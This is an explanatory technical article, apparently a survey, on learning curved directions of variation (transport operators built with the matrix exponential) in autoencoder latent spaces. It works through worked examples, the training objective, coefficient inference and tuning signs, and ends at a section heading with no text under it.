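# Learning interpretable directions of variation in autoencoder latent spaces without transformation labels

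## Autoencoders, latent spaces and directions of variation

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. If the inputs are photographs of faces, each face has a position in the space of these lists, and moving to a nearby position changes the rebuilt face. Some moves produce a change that a person can name, such as darker hair or a smile. Researchers have long wanted to find such moves automatically in data where nobody has labelled which examples differ in hair colour and which in smile.

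The central case is the method in *Learning Identity-Preserving Transformations on Data Manifolds* (Connor, Fallah and Rozell, 2021; published in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2023). It learns a set of matrices, called transport operators, each of which moves points in the latent space along its own curved path. It learns these operators from pairs of images whose features in a pretrained image classifier are close together.

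### Encoder, decoder and latent vector

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, define an autoencoder as a pair of functions. The encoder f takes an input x made of D numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a latent vector z = f(x) made of only d numbers, with d much smaller than D. The decoder g takes z and returns a reconstruction g(z), again made of D numbers. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make the reconstruction loss small. This is the squared difference between input and output, averaged over the n training examples:

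L = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖²

The formula contains no labels because each input is its own target. The latent vector can be much smaller than the input. In Connor and colleagues' face experiments, the encoder compresses a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, into a latent vector of 32 numbers.

If f and g are both linear, minimising this loss gives the same result as principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the flat subspace closest to a set of data points. Nonlinear networks can also follow curved structure. But, as Bandeira and colleagues explain, the loss does not constrain how the latent vectors lie relative to one another. Two similar inputs can receive distant latent vectors, and large empty regions can open up between clusters. Latent vectors from these regions decode to something meaningless, which is a practical problem for anyone who plans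 to move points around in the latent space.

The autoencoders discussed here compress their input through a narrow latent space. Much recent work on interpreting language models relies on a different kind, the sparse autoencoder. Its latent space is high-dimensional, and a penalty keeps most of the entries at zero (*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, 2026).

The variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013), deals with the empty regions by adding randomness and a second loss term. Its encoder returns a mean and a spread for each latent coordinate, which together define a Gaussian, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a random sample of that Gaussian. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far this Gaussian is from a fixed prior, normally the standard Gaussian, which is a round cloud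 centred on the origin. This penalty pushes the latent vectors of the whole dataset towards that cloud, so that clusters overlap and most points near the origin decode to something sensible. The designer controls the strength of the penalty by choosing its weight. According to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the VAEs inside current text-to-image models use a weight of about one millionth, which gives sharp reconstructions but regularises the latent space only mildly.

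### The manifold hypothesis

Compressing thousands of numbers into a few dozen can work only if the data vary in few ways. A well-known set of 698 images shows the face of a sculpture. Each image has 4,096 pixels, but only three things change between images: the camera's horizontal position, its vertical position, and the lighting. The images therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space. Mathematicians call a smooth surface of any dimension a manifold.

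The manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data of interest lie on or near a manifold of much lower dimension. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) gives an algorithm that tests it from random samples. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) offers two intuitions for it. Filling in pixels at random would practically never produce a natural image, so natural images occupy an extremely small part of pixel space. Slightly deforming a natural image can produce another, so that part is smooth rather than a set of isolated points.

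Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the dimension of common image collections from the distances between neighbouring images. They got 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 9 to 26 for CelebA (celebrity faces) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet (labelled photographs), where each image has 150,528 pixel values. The exact figures are not very reliable, because different estimators can disagree widely on the same data. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight estimators on the sculpture images. Six gave answers between 3.5 and 6, but one gave 10 and another nearly 26. It seems safe to conclude that the dimension is far below the number of pixels, but not to give a precise count of the "true" factors in a dataset of faces.

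A single manifold is probably also too simple a picture. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that image data lie on several separate manifolds, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. They note that any handwritten 2 can probably be morphed into any other 2 by passing only through 2s, whereas morphing a 2 into an 8 produces shapes that are neither. They trained a separate generative model for each digit and compared the set with a single model for all digits that used the same amount of compute. The separate models produced more realistic digits (13.5 against 19.1 on a standard error score), while an equally large set of models trained on random groups of digits did worse than either, at 23.7. The pattern did not hold on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 classes, and the researchers attribute this to too few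 images per class. If they are right, a change that is harmless for one class may move a member of another class off its manifold.

### Directions of variation and traversals

On a manifold of faces, one can change the expression or the pose and still have a face at every step. A direction of variation is a rule for making such a move inside the latent space. It takes a latent vector z and an amount c and returns a new latent vector, such that the decoded output changes in some consistent way as c grows, whatever the starting point. An amount of zero leaves z in place, and a negative amount moves it the other way. The simplest rule adds a multiple of a fixed vector v:

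z(c) = z + c·v

A traversal is the row of decoded outputs g(z(c)) for a series of values of c. It is the standard way to inspect a direction, because a change such as a face turning is easy to see in images but hard to recognize from a list of 32 numbers.

In a recent example, Santamaria and colleagues studied an image VAE whose latent vector consists of several channels, each a small grid of numbers. When they added a constant to every number in one channel and decoded the result, the picture changed colour but its content stayed the same. With only three channels, one controls brightness and the other two control the colour axes that also organise early human vision, roughly red–green and blue–yellow. But with more channels, a single channel shifts the image along a mixture of colours, and two different channels may both turn it green.

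The effect also has a limited range. As the added constant grew, the measured colour change rose steadily, while a score for how well edges and textures were preserved stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped. Beyond that point, increasing the constant made the picture greener but also damaged it.

### Why a straight line fails on a circle

Part of this trouble is geometric, as an artificial dataset shows. In *Representing Closed Transformation Paths in Encoded Network Latent Space*, Connor and Rozell (2019) took points on two concentric circles, mapped each point to 20 features, and trained autoencoders with two latent coordinates on the results. A plain autoencoder recovered two separate rings, one inside the other, but a VAE mixed the rings because its Gaussian prior drew all points towards the origin.

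Suppose the inner ring has radius 1, the outer ring has radius 2, and we start on the inner ring at (1, 0). The ring is vertical there, so the best straight direction is v = (0, 1), and moving by c gives the latent vector (1, c). Its distance from the centre is √(1 + c²). For c = 0.1 this is 1.005, a negligible error. For c = 1 it is 1.41, which puts the point in the gap between the rings, where the decoder had no training data. For c = 1.73 it is 2, so the point is on the outer ring, and for larger c it lies outside both rings. No other v would keep the point on the inner ring, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points.

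A rotation, unlike a straight line, keeps a point on its ring. Rotating (1, 0) by an angle c moves it to (cos c, sin c), which is at distance 1 from the origin for every c and returns to the start at c = 2π. The same rotation moves (2, 0) around the outer ring, so one curved direction works for both rings.

Connor and Rozell found the same contrast in data with a natural cycle. With images of handwritten digits, a straight path in the latent space rotated the digit a little and then deformed it into something else. A learned curved path rotated it through 360 degrees with only small changes to its shape, but only after they had trained the network and the path together. Before that, the digit held its shape up to about 45 degrees. In recordings of people walking, a straight path matched the first few frames and then levelled off at a meaningless value.

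The circle, however, is the case most favourable to curved paths. There is no obvious reason for changes in smile or hair colour to loop back to their start, and over a short distance a straight line and a gentle curve are nearly the same, as the example of colour shows. Experiments are needed to determine how much a curved direction improves on a straight one for ordinary images.

### What "unsupervised" can hide

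Connor and colleagues describe their results on faces as unsupervised. Methods called unsupervised in this literature can draw on any of at least five kinds of information.

| Information | What it supplies | Example | Compatible with "without transformation labels"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation label | Which change relates two examples | Connor and Rozell pair a digit with the same digit turned six degrees further | No |
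| Hand-chosen augmentation | A change that a person selects and applies, such as a flip or a rotation | A photograph and its mirror image | No, if it produces the training pairs |
| Class label | What an example shows | Two images of the digit 3 | Yes |
| Time order | Which examples follow one another | Two frames of a walk, five frames apart | Yes |
| Features of a network trained on labels | A measure of similarity | Two faces that are close in the features of an ImageNet classifier | Yes |

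The rotated digits show why the line falls where it does. The training procedure receives only the two images, without the rotation angle. But somebody used that angle to construct the pair, so the images differ only by a rotation and the method has little left to discover. Choosing an augmentation by hand to make pairs has the same effect. Time order provides much weaker supervision, because two frames of a walk differ by whatever happened between them.

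The last row of the table matters most for the central case. ImageNet's labels identify what each photograph shows, not how two photographs differ, so using them is consistent with the claim to need no transformation labels. But the labels come from a very large amount of human sorting, which affects which pictures a network trained on them represents as similar or different. Connor and colleagues also use class labels directly at a later stage, to learn how far each operator can move a given example before its class changes. The method therefore needs no transformation labels, but it does use class labels. Connor and colleagues advise users to keep in mind the biases that a particular form of supervision introduces.

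### Uses of a direction of variation

One reason to look for such directions is to see what a representation encodes. Training does not specify what an autoencoder's latent space should represent, but the space is sometimes orderly. In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders trained on aerodynamic data learned two-dimensional latent spaces that matched the angle of attack and the lift coefficient with a coefficient of determination above 0.99, although the coordinates varied with the random starting weights. This match could be checked because the physical quantities were already known. There is no comparable list of known quantities for faces or clothing, but a person can use a traversal to see what changes and try to name it.

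Directions can also be used to generate new examples. Santamaria and colleagues used the colour directions they found to steer FLUX, a text-to-image model, towards colours specified by number. This raised FLUX's accuracy on a benchmark of finely graded colours from 6% to 81%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. Variations of existing images can also serve as extra training data. People usually make these by rotating, shifting or flipping each image, which covers only the changes they thought to specify.

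The same limitation affects tests of which properties a classifier is insensitive to. A tester moves an image's latent vector along a direction, decodes it at each step, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. If the output stays the same over a long distance, the classifier is insensitive to the property that the direction changes. Testers who write the changes by hand can confirm only the insensitivities they already suspected, but learned directions may reveal others. One operator that Connor and colleagues learned from handwritten digits deepens the curve at the bottom of the digit. It can change a 3, a 5 or a 6 considerably without changing their classifier's output, but it makes a 1 look like an 8.

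## Describing a curved direction with a matrix

Rotating a plane is a matrix multiplication, so a single matrix could move points around both of the concentric rings. The operator model extends this to latent spaces of any dimension. An operator is a d-by-d matrix Ψ that gives each latent vector z the velocity Ψz, whereas a straight direction gives every vector the same velocity v. Because Ψz changes as z moves, the path can curve.

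### From small steps to the matrix exponential

Over a very small amount Δc, the velocity hardly changes, and the point moves from z to z + Δc·Ψz. This equals (I + Δc·Ψ)z, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. To cover a larger amount c, one can divide it into N equal steps and recompute the velocity at each:

z(c) ≈ (I + (c/N)Ψ)ᴺ z(0)

As N grows, the steps shrink and the rule becomes a differential equation with a known solution. Rao and Ruderman (1999), in *Learning Lie Groups for Invariant Visual Perception*, derive it in this way for images:

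dz/dc = Ψz, hence z(c) = expm(Ψc) z(0)

Here expm is the matrix exponential. It has the same series as the ordinary exponential, with matrix powers in place of powers of a number:

expm(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

The series converges for every square matrix. If Ψ is a single number, the formula reduces to continuous compound growth.

For the inner ring, take the matrix Ψ = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], written row by row, and start at z = (1, 0). The velocity there is Ψz = (0, 1), straight up along the ring. At a general point (x, y) it is (−y, x), which is always perpendicular to the line from the centre, so the point never gets closer to the centre or further away. The square of this matrix is −I, and its powers therefore repeat in a cycle of four. Collecting the terms of the series gives the cosine and sine series:

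expm(cΨ) = [[cos c, −sin c], [sin c, cos c]]

At c = π/2, the exponential moves (1, 0) to (0, 1), exactly a quarter of the way round. A single first-order step, (I + cΨ)z, instead gives (1, 1.57), which is at distance 1.86 from the centre, most of the way to the outer ring. Ten smaller steps end at distance 1.13, and a hundred end at 1.01. Both formulas use the same Ψ and nearly agree for small c, so one can learn Ψ from small changes with the first-order formula, which takes less computation, and then use it in the exponential for large changes.

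### Lie groups and combinations of operators

Papers on this model often call Ψ a Lie group operator, or the generator of a Lie group. A set of transformations is a group if applying any two members in sequence gives a member of the set, the set includes the transformation that changes nothing, and every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it. In a Lie group, the members also vary smoothly, as rotations vary with their angle. For matrices, *Unsupervised Transformation Learning via Convex Relaxations* (Hashimoto, Duchi and Liang, 2017) defines such a group simply as a set of invertible matrices closed under multiplication and inversion.

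The transformations that one operator generates always form such a group. Moving by 0.3 and then by 0.5 is the same as moving by 0.8, and moving by −c undoes a move by c. A straight direction has these properties too, but an arbitrary curve through a latent space generally does not.

Real data vary in more than one way, so the model has a set of M operators, each with its own coefficient:

z(c) = expm(c₁Ψ₁ + c₂Ψ₂ + … + c_MΨ_M) z(0)

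The sum inside the brackets is also a d-by-d matrix, so a combination of operators is another curved direction. Scaling all the coefficients together moves a point along it.

Culpepper and Olshausen (2009), in *Learning transport operators for image manifolds*, tested whether a set like this can recover a known surface. They trained on pairs of nearby points on a sphere in three dimensions and started with nine operators, enough to build any 3-by-3 matrix. A penalty on the size of the operators shrank six of them to almost nothing. The paths of the remaining three together trace out the sphere. On the concentric rings, Connor and Rozell started with four operators, and only the rotation remained. In these simple cases, the model recovers the number and form of the independent motions. However, rotations about the origin can generate both surfaces exactly.

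### Eigenvalues: cycling, growing and shrinking

The eigenvalues of Ψ determine what happens to a point in the long run. If Ψu = λu, then u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and a point that starts at u moves as e^(λc)u. In a real matrix, complex eigenvalues come in pairs a ± bi. The imaginary part b sets how fast the point turns, and the real part a sets how fast its distance from the origin grows or shrinks. The rotation matrix above has eigenvalues ±i, whose real part is zero, so the point turns at a constant distance from the origin.

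Now add 0.1 to both eigenvalues by replacing Ψ with Ψ + 0.1·I. The path from (1, 0) becomes

z(c) = e^(0.1c) (cos c, sin c)

One full turn, c = 2π, multiplies the length by e^0.628, or about 1.87, so a point that started on the inner ring has nearly reached the outer one. After two turns its distance from the centre is 3.5, and after ten turns it is 535. With −0.1 in place of 0.1, the point spirals inwards, and each turn reduces its distance from the centre to 53% of what it was.

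Engineers usually prefer the shrinking case in a system that runs forward in time. Here, though, the coefficient can be positive or negative, and changing its sign turns shrinking into growth. Connor and colleagues therefore look for operators whose eigenvalues have real parts close to zero, a condition known as marginal stability. They reason that a latent vector that grows without bound will very likely stop representing the same kind of thing.

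They checked this on handwritten digits, using 16 operators in a ten-dimensional latent space, by measuring the largest real part of each operator's eigenvalues, ignoring sign. When they trained on perceptual neighbours, most operators gave nearly cyclic paths, though one had a large real part. When they trained on pairs that were close in the latent space, all but one of the operators had larger real parts than those trained on perceptual neighbours, and several made latent values grow without bound. On faces, they compared operators trained to fit each pair with few nonzero coefficients to operators trained with all coefficients in use. After adjusting for the typical size of the coefficients, the median of the largest real parts was 0.011 for the first group and 0.031 for the second. The first group also produced better images when the researchers doubled the coefficients to go beyond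 the second image of a pair.

Eigenvalues with small real parts do not guarantee a closed path, or even a bounded one. The matrix [[0, −4], [1, 0]] has eigenvalues ±2i, but it moves points around ellipses, and a point that starts at (0, 1) doubles its distance from the centre before it returns. In higher dimensions, an operator can rotate several planes at different speeds, and if the ratio between two of the speeds is irrational, the path never closes. A matrix whose eigenvalues are all zero can also move a point away without limit, as a pure shift does.

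A bounded path also need not preserve what a person would call identity. Connor and colleagues show a face operator that changes the hairline along a nearly closed path. Starting from a picture of a woman, negative coefficients add a fringe and then turn her into a man with a moustache. Positive coefficients raise the forehead, then produce a man with a high forehead, and finally a man with a fringe who resembles the man at the negative end. The researchers present the nearly closed path as an advantage over straight paths because its points stay in the same neighbourhood of the latent space. That seems right geometrically, but the operator changes apparent gender along with hair, so the name "hairline" would fit only over a limited range.

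Some properties, such as a smile, have no natural cycle. An operator that cycles can still represent smiling over part of its path, but something other than its eigenvalues must then determine the useful range of its coefficient.

### A curved path from a linear map

Papers call this model nonlinear in the sense that z(c) follows a curve as c changes. For any fixed c, however, expm(Ψc) is an ordinary matrix, so the map from the starting point to the end point is linear. Doubling the starting vector doubles the end vector. The decoder is nonlinear, so the image can still change in complicated ways, but the change in the latent space is limited to what a linear map can do.

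The operator Ψ never moves the origin, because Ψ times zero is zero. Points near the origin move slowly, and z and −z always move in opposite directions. If the two rings had their common centre at (5, 5), no 2-by-2 operator could carry points around them, so the encoder would have to learn to place the rings elsewhere.

The operators also cannot add the same vector to every point, so the simplest direction of variation, z + c·v, is not a special case of the model. The standard remedy is to append an extra coordinate that always equals 1. *Learning Lie Group Generators from Trajectories* (Hu, 2025) uses it to write a rotation of the plane together with a shift as a single 3-by-3 matrix, with the rotation in the upper left corner and the shift in the last column. For a pure shift, the generator has v in its last column and zeros everywhere else. Its square is zero, so the exponential series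 stops after two terms and gives exactly z + c·v. The operators of Connor and colleagues act on z without the extra coordinate. Their autoencoder could in principle keep one latent coordinate nearly constant to serve the same purpose, but nothing in the model requires it.

(Shifting the content of a picture is a different matter. It moves each pixel's value to another position, and a matrix that acts on the list of pixels can do that.)

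The order of operations also matters. For example, a quarter turn followed by a stretch that doubles the first coordinate sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), but stretching first and then turning sends it to (0, 2). The formula with the sum inside the exponential applies both at once and gives about (0.37, 1.45). Two operators commute if the order makes no difference, which for matrices X and Y means that XY − YX is zero. When they do not commute, one cannot read a list of coefficients as steps to carry out one at a time.

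Miao and Rao (2007), in *Learning the Lie Groups of Visual Invariance*, estimated how far an image had moved, turned and stretched when all of these happened together. Their errors were larger than for single transformations, which they attribute partly to operators that do not commute. Sohl-Dickstein, Wang and Olshausen (2010), in *An unsupervised algorithm for learning Lie group transformations*, instead multiplied separate exponentials in a fixed order. This makes the order explicit, but the coefficients then depend on it, and for most choices of operators the resulting set is no longer a Lie group.

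The sum has a similar weakness, because its transformations are guaranteed to form a group only if, for any two operators X and Y in the set, XY − YX is a linear combination of operators in the set. The three operators for rotating a sphere meet this condition, but no term in the training objective makes learned operators meet it. The term "Lie group operator" is therefore accurate for each individual operator but somewhat loose for the whole set.

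Culpepper and Olshausen report that operators of this kind cannot capture the overall shape of a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no inside or outside. Their model could still interpolate between points on the surface by piecing together local approximations.

### Learning operators from pixels

Researchers first used this model on raw pixels, where z is the image itself. Rao and Ruderman wanted to explain how a visual system recognises an object that has shifted or turned. They generated random one-dimensional images of 20 pixels, shifted each by half a pixel to the left or right, and used the first-order formula to learn one matrix from 50,000 pairs of original and shifted images. When they put this matrix into the exponential, it could shift an image by 13.5 pixels, 27 times the distance in the training pairs. They did the same for rotation, using random images of up to 9 by 9 pixels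 turned by 0.2 radians. The matrix learned from 5-by-5 images could turn an image by up to 180 degrees in either direction, with small flaws near the edges.

This is strong evidence that a generator learned from small changes extends to large ones, at least when the true transformation has exactly this form. It is weaker evidence that the method can discover transformations, because each dataset contained only one, which the researchers had applied themselves. The method also assumed that the amount of change in each pair was known, so Miao and Rao describe it as semi-supervised.

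Miao and Rao removed that assumption and tried to learn six operators at once: two shifts, rotation, scaling and two kinds of shear. They used 20,000 pairs of random images, with the images in each pair differing by a small mixture of all six. Alternating between estimating the amounts and updating the operators, as Rao and Ruderman's approach suggests, never converged. A statistical procedure that averages over the possible amounts converged to the wrong matrices until the researchers added a step that forces the operators to be orthogonal to one another. With that step, it recovered the six known operators with errors below 1.5%. They then took 10,000 pairs of 6-by-6 patches from consecutive frames of a real aerial video of a toy town. The single operator they learned resembled a horizontal shift, which matched the camera's movement.

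Culpepper and Olshausen, who introduced the name "transport operators", kept the full exponential during training. They trained 16 operators on pairs of 11-by-11 patches from adjacent frames of film shot by a camera flying over African landscapes. The strongest was again a shift in the main direction of motion. They then inferred the motion in 1,000 pairs from a second film and continued it five frames ahead. The predictions had a signal-to-noise ratio of 7, compared with 5 for the first-order formula and 1 for assuming no change. The gain over the first-order formula is much smaller than the quarter-turn example might suggest, presumably because little changes in so few frames.

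Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trained on patches of 17 by 17 pixels from consecutive video frames, but used 13 by 13 patches for their largest model, which had 15 operators, to save computation. Without supervision, this model learned shifts, changes of intensity and contrast, and versions of these confined to part of the patch. It also learned several operators that the researchers could not interpret.

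The patches stayed small because an operator on N pixels has N² entries, and the computation needed for training grows even faster. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues note that directly computing how the exponential depends on the entries of Ψ takes on the order of N⁶ operations. Doubling the side of a patch quadruples N and multiplies the number of operations by 4,096. They reduced the exponent from 6 to about 2.4 by storing each operator as its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so that the exponential acts on single numbers. This excludes matrices without a full set of eigenvectors. Their example is a shift in which content leaves the frame instead of reappearing on the other side.

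Larger images also made inference harder. When a picture has moved by several pixels, many wrong coefficients give a better match than nearby values do, and a search can stop at any of them. Miao and Rao restarted the search from several points, but the number of restarts needed grows exponentially with the number of operators. Culpepper and Olshausen matched blurred images first and then sharper ones. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues blurred each image along the path of the operator itself, which made the search more reliable.

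Pixel operators could nonetheless transfer between objects. Connor and Rozell (2018), in *Unsupervised learning of manifold models for neural coding of physical transformations*, trained an operator on 1,000 images of the digit 8, each paired with the same image turned by 2.5 degrees. The operator turned a letter M by nearly 45 degrees with little distortion. But rotation moves pixels in the same way whatever the picture shows, whereas the pixels that change in a smile depend on where the mouth is. One fixed matrix on pixels would have to suit every mouth position.

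Culpepper and Olshausen proposed moving the operators from pixels to a learned representation of the image, as did Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. *Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators* (2023) gives the same reason for this, that learning in the data space is often impractical because of its high dimension. A single operator on the pixels of a 64 by 64 colour photograph would have about 151 million entries. Connor and colleagues use 32-number latent vectors for faces, so each of the 40 operators they trained together has 1,024 entries.

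## Learning the operators inside an autoencoder

When operators act on pixels, the data fix the space they act in. In a latent space, the encoder determines where each input goes, so training can adapt the space and the operators to each other. Connor and Rozell designed the manifold autoencoder to do this. Connor and colleagues kept its objective and training phases but changed how they chose the pairs and computed the coefficients.

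### The objective, term by term

The encoder turns the two examples of a point pair into latent vectors z₀ and z₁. The operators must then account for the move from z₀ to z₁. The objective is the one that Culpepper and Olshausen wrote for images, applied to latent vectors:

E = ½‖z₁ − expm(c₁Ψ₁ + … + c_MΨ_M) z₀‖² + (γ/2) Σₘ ‖Ψₘ‖² + ζ Σₘ |cₘ|

The first term is the squared distance between the target z₁ and the point to which the operators move z₀. The second penalizes large operators by summing the squares of all their entries, with weight γ. The third is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, with weight ζ. All pairs share the same operators, but each pair has its own coefficients.

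The L1 penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which a penalty on their squares would not do. The aim is for a few operators to explain each pair.

The size penalty has two purposes, according to Connor (2021), in *Structured Learning with Manifold Representations of Natural Data Variations*. It stops the operators from growing, and it removes those that no pair needs. A short calculation shows why one term can do both. Multiply an operator by s and divide its coefficients by s. The path stays the same, so the first term does not change. But the L1 cost becomes ζ|c|/s, where |c| is the average size of the operator's coefficient over the pairs, and the size cost becomes (γ/2)s²‖Ψ‖². Their sum is smallest when

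s³ = ζ|c| / (γ‖Ψ‖²)

If γ is zero, enlarging the operator always lowers the penalty, so it grows without limit. The best size is zero if no pair uses the operator, because |c| is then zero. Otherwise, γ and ζ together determine the best size, which doubles when ζ increases eightfold.

### Inferring one coefficient by hand

Finding the coefficients of a pair while the operators stay fixed is called inference. Take the rotation operator from the concentric rings, with z₀ = (1, 0) and z₁ = (0.960, 0.280). Both vectors have length 1, and z₁ is 0.284 radians, or about 16 degrees, further round the ring. Let ζ be 0.1. The size penalty is constant here, so we can leave it out. The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle a is 2 − 2 cos a, which gives

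E(c) = 1 − cos(0.284 − c) + 0.1|c|

For positive c, the slope of this function is 0.1 − sin(0.284 − c). It is zero when 0.284 − c = arcsin(0.1), or about 0.100, so the best coefficient is 0.184.

The inferred coefficient is 35% too small even though the operator is exactly right for this pair, an effect known as shrinkage. The shortfall is about 0.1 whatever the angle, so it is proportionally larger for small changes. Two points 0.15 radians apart get a coefficient of only 0.05, and two points less than 0.1 apart get zero.

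A larger penalty weight ζ can remove the path altogether. At c = 0, the objective's slope towards positive c is ζ − sin(0.284), or about ζ − 0.280. Once ζ reaches about 0.28, any move away from zero raises the L1 penalty by more than it lowers the distance term, so the best coefficient is zero.

Connor and colleagues find the coefficients by repeating two operations. They first take a step of size α down the slope of the distance term alone. They then apply soft-thresholding, which moves the result towards zero by αζ and stops at zero if it would cross:

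T(c) = sign(c) · max(|c| − αζ, 0)

With α = 1 in our example, the first step goes from 0 to 0.280, and thresholding reduces it to 0.180. The second step goes to 0.284, and thresholding reduces it to 0.184, which matches the answer to three decimals. With ζ = 0.3, the first step also reaches 0.280, but thresholding returns it to zero, so every later step repeats the first.

The real algorithm takes much smaller steps. The first has size 0.01, each later one is 1.5% smaller than the last, and the search stops after at most 800 steps, so they add up to no more than 0.67. In our example, a search from zero would stop at about 0.09, half the best value. Longer latent vectors or larger operators make the slope steeper and the search faster, so the scale of the latent space affects the result. The scale also changes the effect of the L1 penalty, because doubling the length of both vectors quadruples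 the penalty weight at which the path disappears. Connor and colleagues advise rescaling the latent vectors before inference so that their entries lie roughly between −1 and 1.

As with pixels, the search can end at the wrong minimum. E(c) has a second minimum at c = −5.90, where the operator carries the point almost all the way round in the other direction. The remaining distance is the same, but the L1 penalty is 32 times as large, and any search that starts below −2.96 will end there or at a still worse minimum. Connor, Olshausen and Rozell (2023), in *Learning Internal Representations of 3D Transformations from 2D Projected Inputs*, met this problem when they used operators to infer the depth of points on a rotating object. Like Miao and Rao, they restarted each search from several random values, but accuracy still fell when the object turned more than about 5 degrees between frames,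 because random starts were then less likely to be near the right answer. In the experiments on digits, clothing and faces, the search starts close to zero and runs once per pair, which seems reasonable if the two examples are similar.

### Alternating between coefficients and operators

For each batch of training pairs, the algorithm first infers all the coefficients with the operators fixed. It then fixes the coefficients and takes one gradient step on the operators, a small change in the direction that lowers E fastest. *MANGO* (Ancelin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that learning the coefficients and operators at the same time can make training unstable.

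In the example, the coefficient of 0.184 leaves the point 0.1 radians short of its target, so the gradient of the distance term makes the operator larger. If the operator doubled, the best coefficient would fall to 0.117 and the point would move 0.234 radians, which halves the shortfall. The size penalty limits this growth.

If ζ is so large that every coefficient is zero, the matrix exponential is the identity whatever the operators are, so the distance term has no effect on them. Only the size penalty acts, and it shrinks them. Smaller operators need larger coefficients to produce the same path, and ζ penalizes larger coefficients, so the next round of inference gives zero again. The run cannot recover without a change of settings.

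### Three phases

Connor and Rozell train the manifold autoencoder in three phases:

1. They train the encoder and decoder on the reconstruction loss alone.
2. They fix both networks and train the operators on encoded pairs.
3. They train the networks and the operators together, which they call fine-tuning.

Connor and colleagues write the joint objective of the third phase as

J = λ(‖x₀ − g(z₀)‖² + ‖x₁ − g(z₁)‖²) + (1 − λ)E

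Values of λ between 0.5 and 0.75 worked well for them. They alternate 50 training steps on the networks with 50 on the operators, and occasionally take steps on the reconstruction loss alone to keep the images sharp. They report that separate phases help them learn the operators stably.

Nothing in the first phase makes natural changes correspond to matrices acting about the origin. The third phase can move the latent vectors so that they do, which makes the final latent space different from the one the autoencoder learned by itself. The operators therefore describe the changed space, which is a limitation for anyone who wants to use them to inspect an existing network.

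Fine-tuning needs the reconstruction loss. *Manifold Contrastive Learning with Variational Lie Group Operators* points out that without it, the encoder could map every input to the same vector, and operators that move nothing would fit perfectly. The reconstruction loss prevents this because the decoder could not rebuild different images from one vector. It is less effective at preventing latent vectors from shrinking. If the encoder halves every latent vector, the distance term falls to a quarter, and the decoder can compensate by doubling its input. Connor and colleagues saw operators and latent vectors shrink substantially together when γ was too large in this phase. They usually lower γ before fine-tuning, for example from 0.00001 to 0.0000005 on faces.

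*Manifold Contrastive Learning* shows that not every system with operators needs the phases. It trains everything at once from random weights, without a decoder. Its encoder learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one photograph and different vectors to different photographs. To prevent collapse, the distance term moves only the path towards the target z₁, not z₁ itself. Without this restriction, the accuracy of a simple classifier on the learned features fell from 38.7% to 32.0% on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

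### Pruning, settings and failed runs

Because unused operators shrink, one can start with too many and discard the surplus. Connor and Rozell discard every operator smaller than 70% of the largest one before fine-tuning. This rule is strict, since an operator 60% as large as the largest may still be useful. Connor and colleagues instead recommend adding operators until some of them shrink to zero. Six of their 16 operators did so on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On faces, they show the paths of all 40 operators, so apparently none shrank to zero, and by their own rule 40 may have been too few.

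The table gives the settings for the second phase. The first three rows come from Connor and Rozell, and the other three from Connor and colleagues.

| Data | Operators at start | Operators kept | ζ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentric circles | 4 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Rotated digits | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00008 |
| Walking | 10 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| MNIST | 16 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.000002 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
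| Faces (CelebA) | 40 | 40 | 1.5 | 0.00001 |

The weights vary enormously, partly because the latent spaces differ in scale. Their effect depends on the data. On spheres and other surfaces that operators can reproduce exactly, Culpepper and Olshausen could change either weight tenfold and still get the same solution. Where no exact solution existed, changing the weights traded accuracy against sparsity. Images of faces and clothing presumably have no exact solution either, so the number of surviving operators depends partly on the weights and isn't a count of the ways faces vary.

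Connor and colleagues choose γ first and then make ζ as large as they can while the operators still reach their targets. They also describe how to recognise a run that is going wrong:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| All operators shrink towards zero | γ too large | Lower γ |
| All coefficients are zero | ζ too large | Lower ζ |
| Every pair uses every operator | ζ too small | Raise ζ |
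| Operators grow until the objective is no longer a valid number | ζ too large relative to γ | Lower ζ or raise γ |
| Many operator steps increase the distance term | Learning rate too high, or unsuitable weights | Lower the learning rate; during fine-tuning, lower γ or the networks' learning rate |

A further warning sign, which no single setting controls, is that most operators send latent vectors rapidly towards infinity.

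These signs only show whether the optimisation is working. A run can pass every check and still produce operators that change several properties of a face at once, because the objective has no term for what a person would recognise as one property.

### The cost of inference

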